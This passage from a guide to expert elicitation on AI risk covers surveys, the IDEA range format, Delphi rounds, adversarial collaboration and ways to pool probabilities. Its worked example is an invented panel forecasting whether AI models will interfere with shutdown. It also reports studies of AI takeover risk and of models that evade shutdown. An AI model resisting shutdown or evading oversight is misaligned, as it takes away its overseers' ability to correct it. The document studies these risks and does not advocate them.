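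One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that group, polled the attendees, and then presented the result as the view of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the group represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Of the 59 people polled, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger that several of the recommended memos had stressed.

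The person who ran the survey replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This reasonably answers the complaint about the memos but does not address the invitations. The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. Another commenter usefully suggested checking whether the summit had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought.

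O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a random selection of authors instead of hand-picking a panel, but few replied. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are only 4.3% of those invited. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse and 9% for misinformation.

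O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hide the diversity of their views, and exclude other ways of thinking about risk. An open question lets respondents raise concerns the organisers had not thought of. But it cannot replace asking for a probability, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

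The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to as much as 12%, more than any single category. But researchers named the various kinds of harmful or careless use about twice as often, at nearly 25% combined.

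Most of Berg and colleagues' respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years. In 2024 most of them did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that the rest of the community did. They correctly predicted which research directions their colleagues favoured. Their views on timing are now mainly of historical interest, but their mistake about the community's views shows that asking a few insiders what the field thinks can give the wrong answer.

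### Deciding whom to invite

Organisers should write down what counts as expertise before they list candidates. For the shutdown statement, they might include anyone who, in the past three years, has done published or in-company research on how AI systems respond to oversight, or has published a reasoned criticism of such research. The second criterion includes sceptics who would not call themselves safety researchers.

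Choosing the most eminent people may not produce the most accurate panel. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants to predict quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef, and compared the predictions with monitoring data. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants also recommended other people as experts, but nobody had recommended the most accurate participants. They named men 85 times and women 37 times, although the women who took part were better calibrated than the men.

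Those questions were about measurements a few months away. Experience may matter more for forecasts about AI in 2028. Still, the result gives organisers little reason to recruit by reputation, and doing so would also favour people already prominent in one school of thought.

A better method is to recruit by research approach. The list for the shutdown statement could include people who train models at AI companies, outside evaluators, interpretability researchers, theorists who study corrigibility, and academics who doubt that shutdown is a serious problem. The organisers can ask people in each group to nominate panellists, including the person they consider the best critic of their own view.

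The people choosing the panel should fix the groups and the number of places in each before sending any invitations, because the grouping affects an average that counts every group equally. If Field's academics had formed two groups with the same mean, that average would have been 2.47 instead of 2.31.

The right number of people depends on the purpose. For a good group average, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) recommend 5 to 12 people in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, with little gain from adding more. In the reef study, averaging the answers of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than averaging those of a typical group of five to nine. Six people are enough to show that a range of views exists, but too few to show how common each view is or whether theorists generally differ from evaluators.

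Organisers also need to allow for people dropping out. For the reef study, Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 101 agreed to take part, 76 answered the first round and 58 answered the second. At that rate, an organiser would need to send about 32 invitations to get six complete sets of answers.

The final report should say how many people in each group the organisers invited, and how many declined, never replied or dropped out, with any reasons they gave. It should not name people who declined unless they consent. Suppose the organisers invite ten researchers, six answer, and two of the six give the shutdown statement a probability above 50%. The share of all ten who would do so could be from 20% to 60%. If readers learn that the four who didn't answer were academics who thought the question alarmist, they can guess that the true share is near the bottom of that range.

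### Asking for a range before a best guess

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) describes a procedure in which everyone answers alone before seeing anyone else's answers. The organisers first hold a meeting or call to explain the purpose and definitions, and can send out practice questions with known answers. They ask at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

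The guide advises holding back most background data until the first answers are in, because people's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen. For the shutdown statement, the briefing would therefore leave out the failure rates from current tests. Some respondents will know them anyway, and the organisers can share them with everyone before the second round.

For a quantity, such as the percentage of runs in which a model will interfere with its shutdown, the guide recommends the four-step format. The respondent answers these questions in order:

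1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Starting with the extremes is supposed to make people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. The fourth answer, their confidence in the range, can't be below 50%, because anyone who gave a lower figure would be saying that the true value is probably outside their own range, which people rarely mean.

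Since respondents choose different levels of confidence, the organisers rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose a researcher gives a lowest value of 1%, a highest of 10% and a best estimate of 3%, with 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60:

lower end = 3 − (3 − 1) × 80/60 ≈ 0.3%

upper end = 3 + (10 − 3) × 80/60 ≈ 12.3%.

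This is a convenient assumption, and the researcher might have stretched the range differently. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, which uses data from the reef study, warns that such rescaling adds noise to measures of calibration. The organisers should therefore show each respondent the rescaled range and let them correct it.

The shutdown statement needs fewer questions because it asks for the probability of a single event. Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest, highest and best probability and leave out the fourth question, which would ask people how confident they are in their own confidence. The range still shows how firm the answer is. A researcher who gives 40% with a range of 35% to 45% has a settled view, while one who gives 40% with a range of 5% to 80% is close to guessing. The event will either happen or not, so nobody can later check whether the range was right, and only the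 best probability can receive a Brier score.

### How well the four-step format works

People are usually overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step format in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier studies of other formats.

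In two of the three studies, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared the four-step format with one in which the organisers set the confidence level in advance. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by about 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested whether the order of the questions matters in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. In three experiments with 550 people from Canada and the United States, some gave their best estimate before the range and others gave it afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to the width of the ranges or to how often they contained the truth. On average, 80% ranges contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last. Everyone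 chose their own confidence level, so the experiments did not test whether the fourth question helps.

Together, the studies suggest that letting people state their own confidence probably reduces overconfidence somewhat, and that asking for the extremes first makes little difference. The format takes so little effort that it is worth using anyway. None of the studies involved alignment researchers, but until someone tests them, organisers should assume that a stated 80% range will contain the truth only about two-thirds of the time. The reef study found a similar rate, 69%, in its first round.

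Mandel and colleagues point to another method with better results, in which organisers ask for a few logically related probabilities and then adjust the answers to obey the rules of probability. The earlier wording check, which pairs the shutdown statement with its opposite, can also be used this way, because the organisers can scale the two answers to add up to 100%.

### Reasons, "don't know" and anonymity

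Every respondent should write a few sentences explaining their answer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends this because written reasons can reveal biases and help to explain unusual answers. They can also expose mistakes. In the reef study, one participant confused the question about starfish density with one about coral cover and entered 60, then corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. Without that discussion, the organisers might have taken the error for an extreme opinion.

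The form should also offer "don't know" as a separate answer. A researcher who gives 50% is saying that the event is as likely as not, which is different from having no view. CaML could not tell from its polls whether people who chose the midpoint were neutral or unsure. Experts are unlikely to overuse the option. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about the data that companies use to train AI, only 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in an earlier poll. The organisers should report how many people chose "don't know" and should not convert those answers to 50%.

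Researchers may hide their real views if others can trace the answers to them. An employee of an AI company might not want to be on record as giving its models a 90% chance of failing a safety test, and a sceptic might worry about offending colleagues or funders. The reef study used code names. *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation study in health economics, kept answers anonymous but recorded which organisations the policy experts belonged to, so it could still compare groups.

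Code names give little protection on a small panel. If only one of six respondents works on interpretability at a company, anyone in the field may recognise them from that description. The organisers can publish each person's research approach or type of employer, but not both. They can also let respondents check the description and their written reasons before publication. With everyone's consent, the organisers can still publish a list of participants separately from the answers. CaML similarly named its 14 panellists but quoted their comments anonymously.

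### The example panel's answers

The six invented researchers answered the shutdown statement privately, each giving a lowest, highest and best probability and a reason.

| Invented researcher | Approach | Lowest | Highest | Best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains models to follow instructions | 1% | 5% | 2% | Companies will fix the problem once they know that an outsider is testing for it |
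| B | Academic machine learning | 1% | 15% | 5% | The evaluator will probably not publish a suitable test in time |
| C | Interpretability | 3% | 30% | 10% | A plain instruction already prevents most failures |
| D | Outside evaluation | 15% | 70% | 40% | Current failure rates are close to the 1% threshold |
| E | Goals that models learn in training | 45% | 85% | 70% | Training on longer tasks will teach models to keep going until they finish |
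| F | Theory of corrigibility | 75% | 97% | 90% | Capable systems have a reason to stay on, and only one tested model has to fail |

The researchers disagree by more than their own uncertainty can explain. C's highest probability is 30%, while E's lowest is 45%, so each considers the other's best estimate implausible.

The reasons also show that A and B, whose answers of 2% and 5% look similar, expect different behavior from the models. B thinks there is only a 20% chance that the evaluator will publish a suitable test by the deadline, and a 25% chance that a model will fail the test if it appears, which gives 5% overall. A and D both assume the test will appear, so their answers of 2% and 40% estimate only the chance that a model will fail it. B's 25% on that question is closer to D's answer than to A's.

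## Letting researchers respond to each other through Delphi rounds and adversarial collaboration

Answering in private protected the six researchers from pressure to agree, but it also kept A and D from hearing B's doubts about whether the test would appear in time. Hearing those doubts might have lowered their answers. Organisers can let researchers respond to each other in writing through the Delphi method. They can also bring together people who disagree in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project to find evidence that would change their minds.

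### How a Delphi study works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an account of an early experiment there. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The experts never met. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and between questionnaires Dalkey and Helmer passed on some of the information and reasoning that had come up. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the end, the largest was less than three times the smallest. Nobody could check the figures, so the experiment didn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate as they converged.

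Organisers today keep the main features of that design. Participants are anonymous to each other, the organisers control what passes between them, and the group's result is a statistic such as the median, so nobody has to give in for the group to have an answer. For the example panel, the procedure would be:

1. Each researcher answers alone and gives reasons, as the six have already done.
2. The facilitator sends everyone all six answers and all the reasons, without names.
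3. Each researcher privately keeps or changes their answer, and replies to the best argument against it.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.

Because the participants never meet, they learn each other's views only through what the facilitator passes on. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, says that an effective facilitator can greatly raise a study's chances of success. A careless one could reduce F's argument about capable systems to a single weak line, so the panel should get the reasons in full. It should also see all six numbers, because the median is 25% even though nobody gave an answer between 10% and 40%.

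The organisers should set the stopping rule before the first round. Many studies continue until the answers converge, so only people who disagree keep getting asked to reconsider. A safer rule is to stop when the answers are stable, even if they are still far apart. The example panel could have at most three rounds and stop sooner if nobody's answer changes by more than five points between rounds.

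Even a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*, a paper on replacing the experts with language models. That is a drawback in a field where a new model can make the reasons experts gave in the first round out of date before the last round.

### Whether the rounds make answers more accurate

The best-known review of the evidence, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, dates from 1999. It collected studies that compared Delphi groups with other ways of using several people's judgment. Delphi groups did better than the average of people who answered once without interacting in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against groups that simply met and talked, they did better in five comparisons, worse in one and tied in two. They did not consistently beat other structured procedures, so much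 of the benefit may come from having any sensible structure.

A count of wins doesn't measure how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory study differed from Delphi as its inventors conceived it, and that studies had not controlled for factors such as participants' expertise and the kind of feedback they received. A result from people who see only the group's median may not apply to specialists who exchange detailed arguments.

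The reef study by Hemming and colleagues is a newer test with real experts and checkable answers. Participants discussed their first answers and then answered again in private, and both individual and group judgments improved. Part of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous questions. However, every group discussed its answers, so the study cannot show how much people would have improved just by thinking about the questions again.

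This evidence gives organisers fair reason to expect a modest improvement from a second round. It is weaker for questions about advanced AI, where the experts may have none of the relevant facts to share.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

Suppose that in the second round the example panel's estimates move from 2%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% to 10%, 12%, 15%, 35%, 50% and 65%, without anyone offering a new argument. The standard deviation falls from 34 to 21 points. The organisers could announce that the rounds had removed more than a third of the disagreement, even though nobody had learned anything.

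Accuracy scores can hide the problem. If the shutdown statement turns out false, the average of the six researchers' Brier scores improves from 0.245 to 0.140. If it turns out true, the average still improves slightly, from 0.522 to 0.517, because the Brier score penalizes extreme errors heavily and convergence reduces them. But the panel's mean answer falls from 36% to 31%, so its score improves if the statement is false and worsens if it is true. A test of Delphi should therefore check whether the group's combined answer improved, as well as the members' average score.

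People may follow the group without saying so. Lorenz and Fritz examined human experts' answers from an earlier study of ransomware. Their measure of the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 as the experts moved towards the average, but the experts did not give the average as a reason for changing their answers. Reading the experts' stated reasons is therefore not enough to rule out conformity.

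Moving towards the group can be reasonable. If A thinks F is well informed, F's estimate of 90% is some evidence even before F explains it. But if all six researchers adjust to each other this way, the narrower spread makes the panel look as if it had more information than it did in the first round.

The most practical check for a small panel is to have the researchers read the reasons first, with any probabilities removed, and revise their answers. They then see the numbers and may revise again. A change at the first stage can come from an argument, but if someone changes their answer only after seeing the numbers, the change probably comes from knowing what other people said. With a large panel, the organisers could instead show only the numbers to a random half and only the reasons to the other half.

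It also helps to ask researchers for the separate probabilities behind their answers. D's 40% assumed that the test would certainly appear. If B's argument persuades D that there is only a 60% chance of that, D's answer should fall to 0.6 × 40% = 24%, and the facilitator can see why. If A moves from 2% to 10% without changing either the chance that the test appears or the chance that a model fails it, A's own estimates don't support the new answer.

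The facilitator can also repeat the question privately a few weeks later. If a researcher's answer has moved back towards their first-round answer, they probably hadn't firmly changed their mind, although they may just have forgotten the argument.

Real persuasion can increase disagreement. If D's knowledge of current tests convinced E to move from 70% to 80% and nobody else changed their answer, the standard deviation would rise even though E had learned something. The organisers should keep the answers from every round, because the last round alone cannot show how answers changed.

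### A three-round study of AI risks

The largest recent Delphi study in this area is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), mainly by researchers at MIT FutureTech. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, in three rounds held in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, except when naming their top concerns. Between 34 and 163 people claimed expertise in each risk.

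For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they take sensible, affordable precautions. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups were to the risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. In later rounds they saw charts of the earlier answers, other experts' reasons with names removed, and summaries of those reasons.

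Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as reaching consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median and a minimum share fell exactly on it. That share is given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. This discrepancy could change a result: if 55% of experts choose 4, 20% choose 3, 20% choose 5 and 5% choose 2, the ratings reach consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

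The experts agreed most about the extremes. Of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this may come from the scale, which stops at 5, so experts who would have gone higher also had to choose 5.

The study set no consensus rule for the severity of harm, and the experts remained sharply divided over the probability of catastrophe. For "dangerous capabilities", which include deception and a system's ability to copy itself, they put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% on average if current practices continue. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% measures the precision of that average rather than the spread of the experts' answers. About 120 participants said they had expertise in this risk. If roughly 100 to 120 of them answered, the interval implies a standard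 deviation of about 25 percentage points. That is larger than the average, so many experts must have given low figures while a minority gave very high ones.

The experts may not all have been imagining the same catastrophe. More than a million deaths would count, as would financial losses above $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert thinking of financial losses could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths, even if both expect the same things from AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also report more disagreement about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, where people can base their estimates on past cases.

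The supplement has no table or chart of how answers changed between rounds, but it does include comments from individuals who changed their minds. One expert assigned more responsibility to regulators after further reflection, reasoning that only they can set binding standards. Another complained that fellow panellists were overlooking users' role in producing toxic content. Clearly some participants read and considered the others' reasons, but a few comments cannot show how much of the final agreement already existed in September. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to find out.

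The missing figures matter for two reasons. First, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers, so people could leave them unchanged. This saves effort and gives some protection against drifting towards the group, but it may also have discouraged people from reconsidering. Second, 58 experts did not complete all three rounds. If those who left held more unusual views, the spread of answers would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

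The study shows the disagreement about catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration as a possible way to resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this with people who disagreed about AI risk, after a large tournament failed to bring their views closer together.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Participants forecast dozens of events, exchanged written arguments and tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

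Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert's final estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' study of the follow-up project.

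The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both forecasts were too late. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which suggests that general attitudes to danger, as well as beliefs about AI, explain some of the gap.

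Participants blamed the format for some of the failure. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the original reasoning was hard to remember. This participant's team had about a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames, and the participant thought a team of three to five would have been more engaging. Another wanted calls to examine each other's assumptions. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

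Anonymity and written exchanges protect a Delphi panel from social pressure, but these comments suggest that they also make it easy to ignore an argument or give up on the conversation. Critics of the tournament also said that many of its experts knew little about machine learning, and that many participants had not encountered the main arguments about AI risk before. If either complaint were the whole explanation, the disagreement should have shrunk once better-prepared people had talked to each other at length.

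### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Researchers in other fields have used adversarial collaboration to settle disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. It found that personal conflicts were generally minor and that the projects needed more work at the start than ordinary collaborations. The projects usually produced a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The survey reached only people who had completed a project, so it probably makes the method look easier than it is.

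For the project on AI risk, which ran in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%.

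Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each participant had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for more careful forecasts on four.

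| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried concerned participant.

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, but little of this came from arguments made during the project. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI, a response that was growing quickly after GPT-4's release that spring. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave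 no reason. A comparison group that followed the news without taking part would have shown how much of the change was due to the collaboration.

At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, and some participants still felt misunderstood by the other side. But if people can state an argument fairly after weeks of discussion and still reject it, hearing it again is unlikely to change their minds.

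The participants discovered that they agreed about more than their forecasts suggested. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned participants. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, and the concerned participants gave 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

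They also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Alignment researchers who disagree about the theory of shutdown may well differ in similar ways about which evidence to trust.

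### What a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured a crux's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to change someone's beliefs. In their example, a concerned participant gives catastrophe a 25% probability and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her probability of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if not, she will raise it to 29.7%. If she expected her probability to fall on average, she should already have lowered it. Her answers are consistent because the average she expects is her current probability, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

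Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, gives one way to put a value on the question. For a probability *p* it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when they are at 50%. The participant's entropy is now 0.811. After she learns whether the event happened, it will on average be 0.2 × *H*(6.2%) + 0.8 × *H*(29.7%) = 0.769. The question therefore removes 0.042 of her 0.811, or about 5%. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

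The matching example for a sceptic starts at 1%, and the event again has a 20% chance. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not. These small changes would remove about 9% of the sceptic's uncertainty on average. Both results fit the finding of Rosenberg and colleagues that at least half of each group had a question 5–10% as informative as an oracle's answer.

A question can be important and still have no value as a crux. In an example the Forecasting Research Institute published with the project's data, a sceptic gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack killing or injuring at least a hundred people before 2030. The sceptic's probability of catastrophe was 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question's value as a crux was zero. Participants also found that popular topics, such as the economic effects of AI over the next few years, made weak cruxes.

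A question can inform one person without reducing a disagreement between two, and the project measured the two effects separately. Suppose researchers C and E from the example panel, who gave the shutdown statement 10% and 70%, consider whether an outside evaluator will find, by the end of 2027, that training on longer tasks makes models interfere with shutdown more often.

| Invented researcher | Chance of this finding | Shutdown statement if found | Shutdown statement if not found | Current answer |
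|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| E | 75% | 85% | 25% | 70% |

They are now 60 points apart. A positive finding would narrow the gap to 55 points, and a negative one to 20. If the chance of a positive finding is 47.5%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 0.475 × 55 + 0.525 × 20 = 37 points. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that E's prediction about training fails.

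The crux can be expected to narrow the gap between C and E because they disagree about what the evaluator will find. Suppose C also gave the finding a 75% chance, and would answer 12% with the finding and 4% without it, which still averages to 10%. The gap between C and E would be 73 points with the finding and 21 without it. The expected gap would be 0.75 × 73 + 0.25 × 21 = 60 points, the same as now. Two people who give the possible results the same probabilities cannot expect the answer to bring them closer on average, unless one result would reverse which of them is more worried.

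One of the best shared cruxes in the real project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theory had, and concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

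The question closes in 2030, though a positive finding could settle it sooner. Biyani and colleagues found failures to comply with shutdown requests in 2026, but these do not settle it, because ignoring a request in a test takes much less capability than surviving and spreading without human help.

A value of 5% is disappointing, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives a good reason to expect small numbers. If two people knew of a single question that would resolve most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can put at most a 10% chance on later raising it to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already averages out to 0.1%. Several cruxes together might do more, but the project did not ask about combinations of answers.

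The wording of a crux can also make it less useful. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts, so they give different answers about what the event would mean. Organisers should describe several possible outcomes, as when testing the shutdown statement, and ask for a response to each.

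Most of the strongest cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Each group also thought it would be highly informative if its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that such a change would signal surprising new evidence, although people may also defer to their peers. When members of a Delphi panel change their views in the same direction, it is similarly unclear whether they are responding to evidence or deferring to each other.

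The organisers of the example panel would gain the most by pairing C with E, because their ranges do not overlap and their reasons lead to different predictions. Each could summarise the other's view, revising the summary until the other accepts it. They could then agree on a test, write down how each result would change their answers, and send the plan to the rest of the panel. Even if their answers stay at 10% and 70%, a funder would know which experiment to pay for.

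### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi studies with language models in place of both the experts and the facilitator. A typical panel had five members, all running on the same model but told to act as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

They first tested the models on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how often AI agents complete hacking or security tasks. The panel had to estimate a hidden success rate from the other results. Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. Each panel answered only once, so these results don't show whether Delphi rounds help.

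Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, running two rounds for each. GPT-5.1's estimates of the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop malware differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The match was poorer for distant or open-ended questions. In a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts' median.

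Agreement within a model panel means very little. In the ransomware study, when one model played different specialists, their answers were 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after feedback. When different models played the same specialist, the answers were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 points apart after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models as signs of uncertainty. Neither measure would be a good substitute for disagreement among alignment researchers, and a model's answers about shutdown may reflect what its developer trained it to say about AI safety.

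Language models could still help organisers prepare. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explored using them to organise information, structure a scientific dispute and propose experiments. In the ransomware study, the models' reasons also exposed a badly worded question. It gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Panellists were meant to estimate the payment alone, but most of the model panellists started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question more clearly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could use models to check the shutdown statement for similar faults in an afternoon, before taking up any researcher's time.

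## Combining answers with equal weights

Discussion can leave a panel as divided as it began. After the last round, the six invented researchers might still give the shutdown statement 2%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 90%, but a funder doing a cost-benefit calculation would need one number. The simplest way to get one is to count all six equally. Several rules do this, and they give very different results on a divided panel.

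### Four rules and how they mislead

The arithmetic mean of the six answers is 36%. This is a linear pool (a weighted arithmetic mean) with equal weights. The median is 25%, halfway between the two middle answers, 10% and 40%.

Another rule averages log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and −2.20 at 10%. The panel's log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. They average −1.07, which converts back to 26%. Extremising multiplies that average by a factor above 1 before converting it back, which pushes the result away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, −1.07 becomes −1.60, or 17%.

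A few high answers can pull the mean far above what most people believe. If five researchers gave a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a sixth gave it 30%, the mean would be about 5%, fifty times the typical answer. The same effect explains how the median for extinction from AI in Grace and colleagues' survey could be 5% when the mean was 16.2%.

The median avoids this because it depends only on the middle of the panel. It would still be 25% if A and B had said 10% and E and F had said 40%. That protects it against typing errors and wild guesses, but it also discards information about how worried or confident the others are. The median is also unstable on a divided panel. If F had declined to take part, the median would be 10% and the mean 25%. If A had declined, the median would be 40% and the mean 43%.

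Averaging log-odds gives answers near 0% or 100% a lot of influence. If A said 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would still be 36% and the median 25%, but the log-odds average would fall from 26% to 12%. An answer of exactly 0% would make the result 0%, unless someone else said 100%, in which case the average would be undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of combined AI forecasts, uses 50% in that case.

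This sensitivity is useful if A has the evidence to distinguish one chance in fifty from one in ten thousand. But the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of percentages and odds suggests that many people can't report small probabilities reliably. For rare catastrophes, log-odds averaging therefore depends most on exactly how small the reported probabilities are, which is the least reliable part of the answers.

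Log-odds averaging does work better when some people write 50% because they have no idea. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives an example with five AI forecasts, four at about 95% and one failed run recorded as 50%. The failed run lowers the mean by about 9 points but the log-odds average by only about 4. A "don't know" option on the form solves the same problem for human respondents.

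### Why the mean beats the average member

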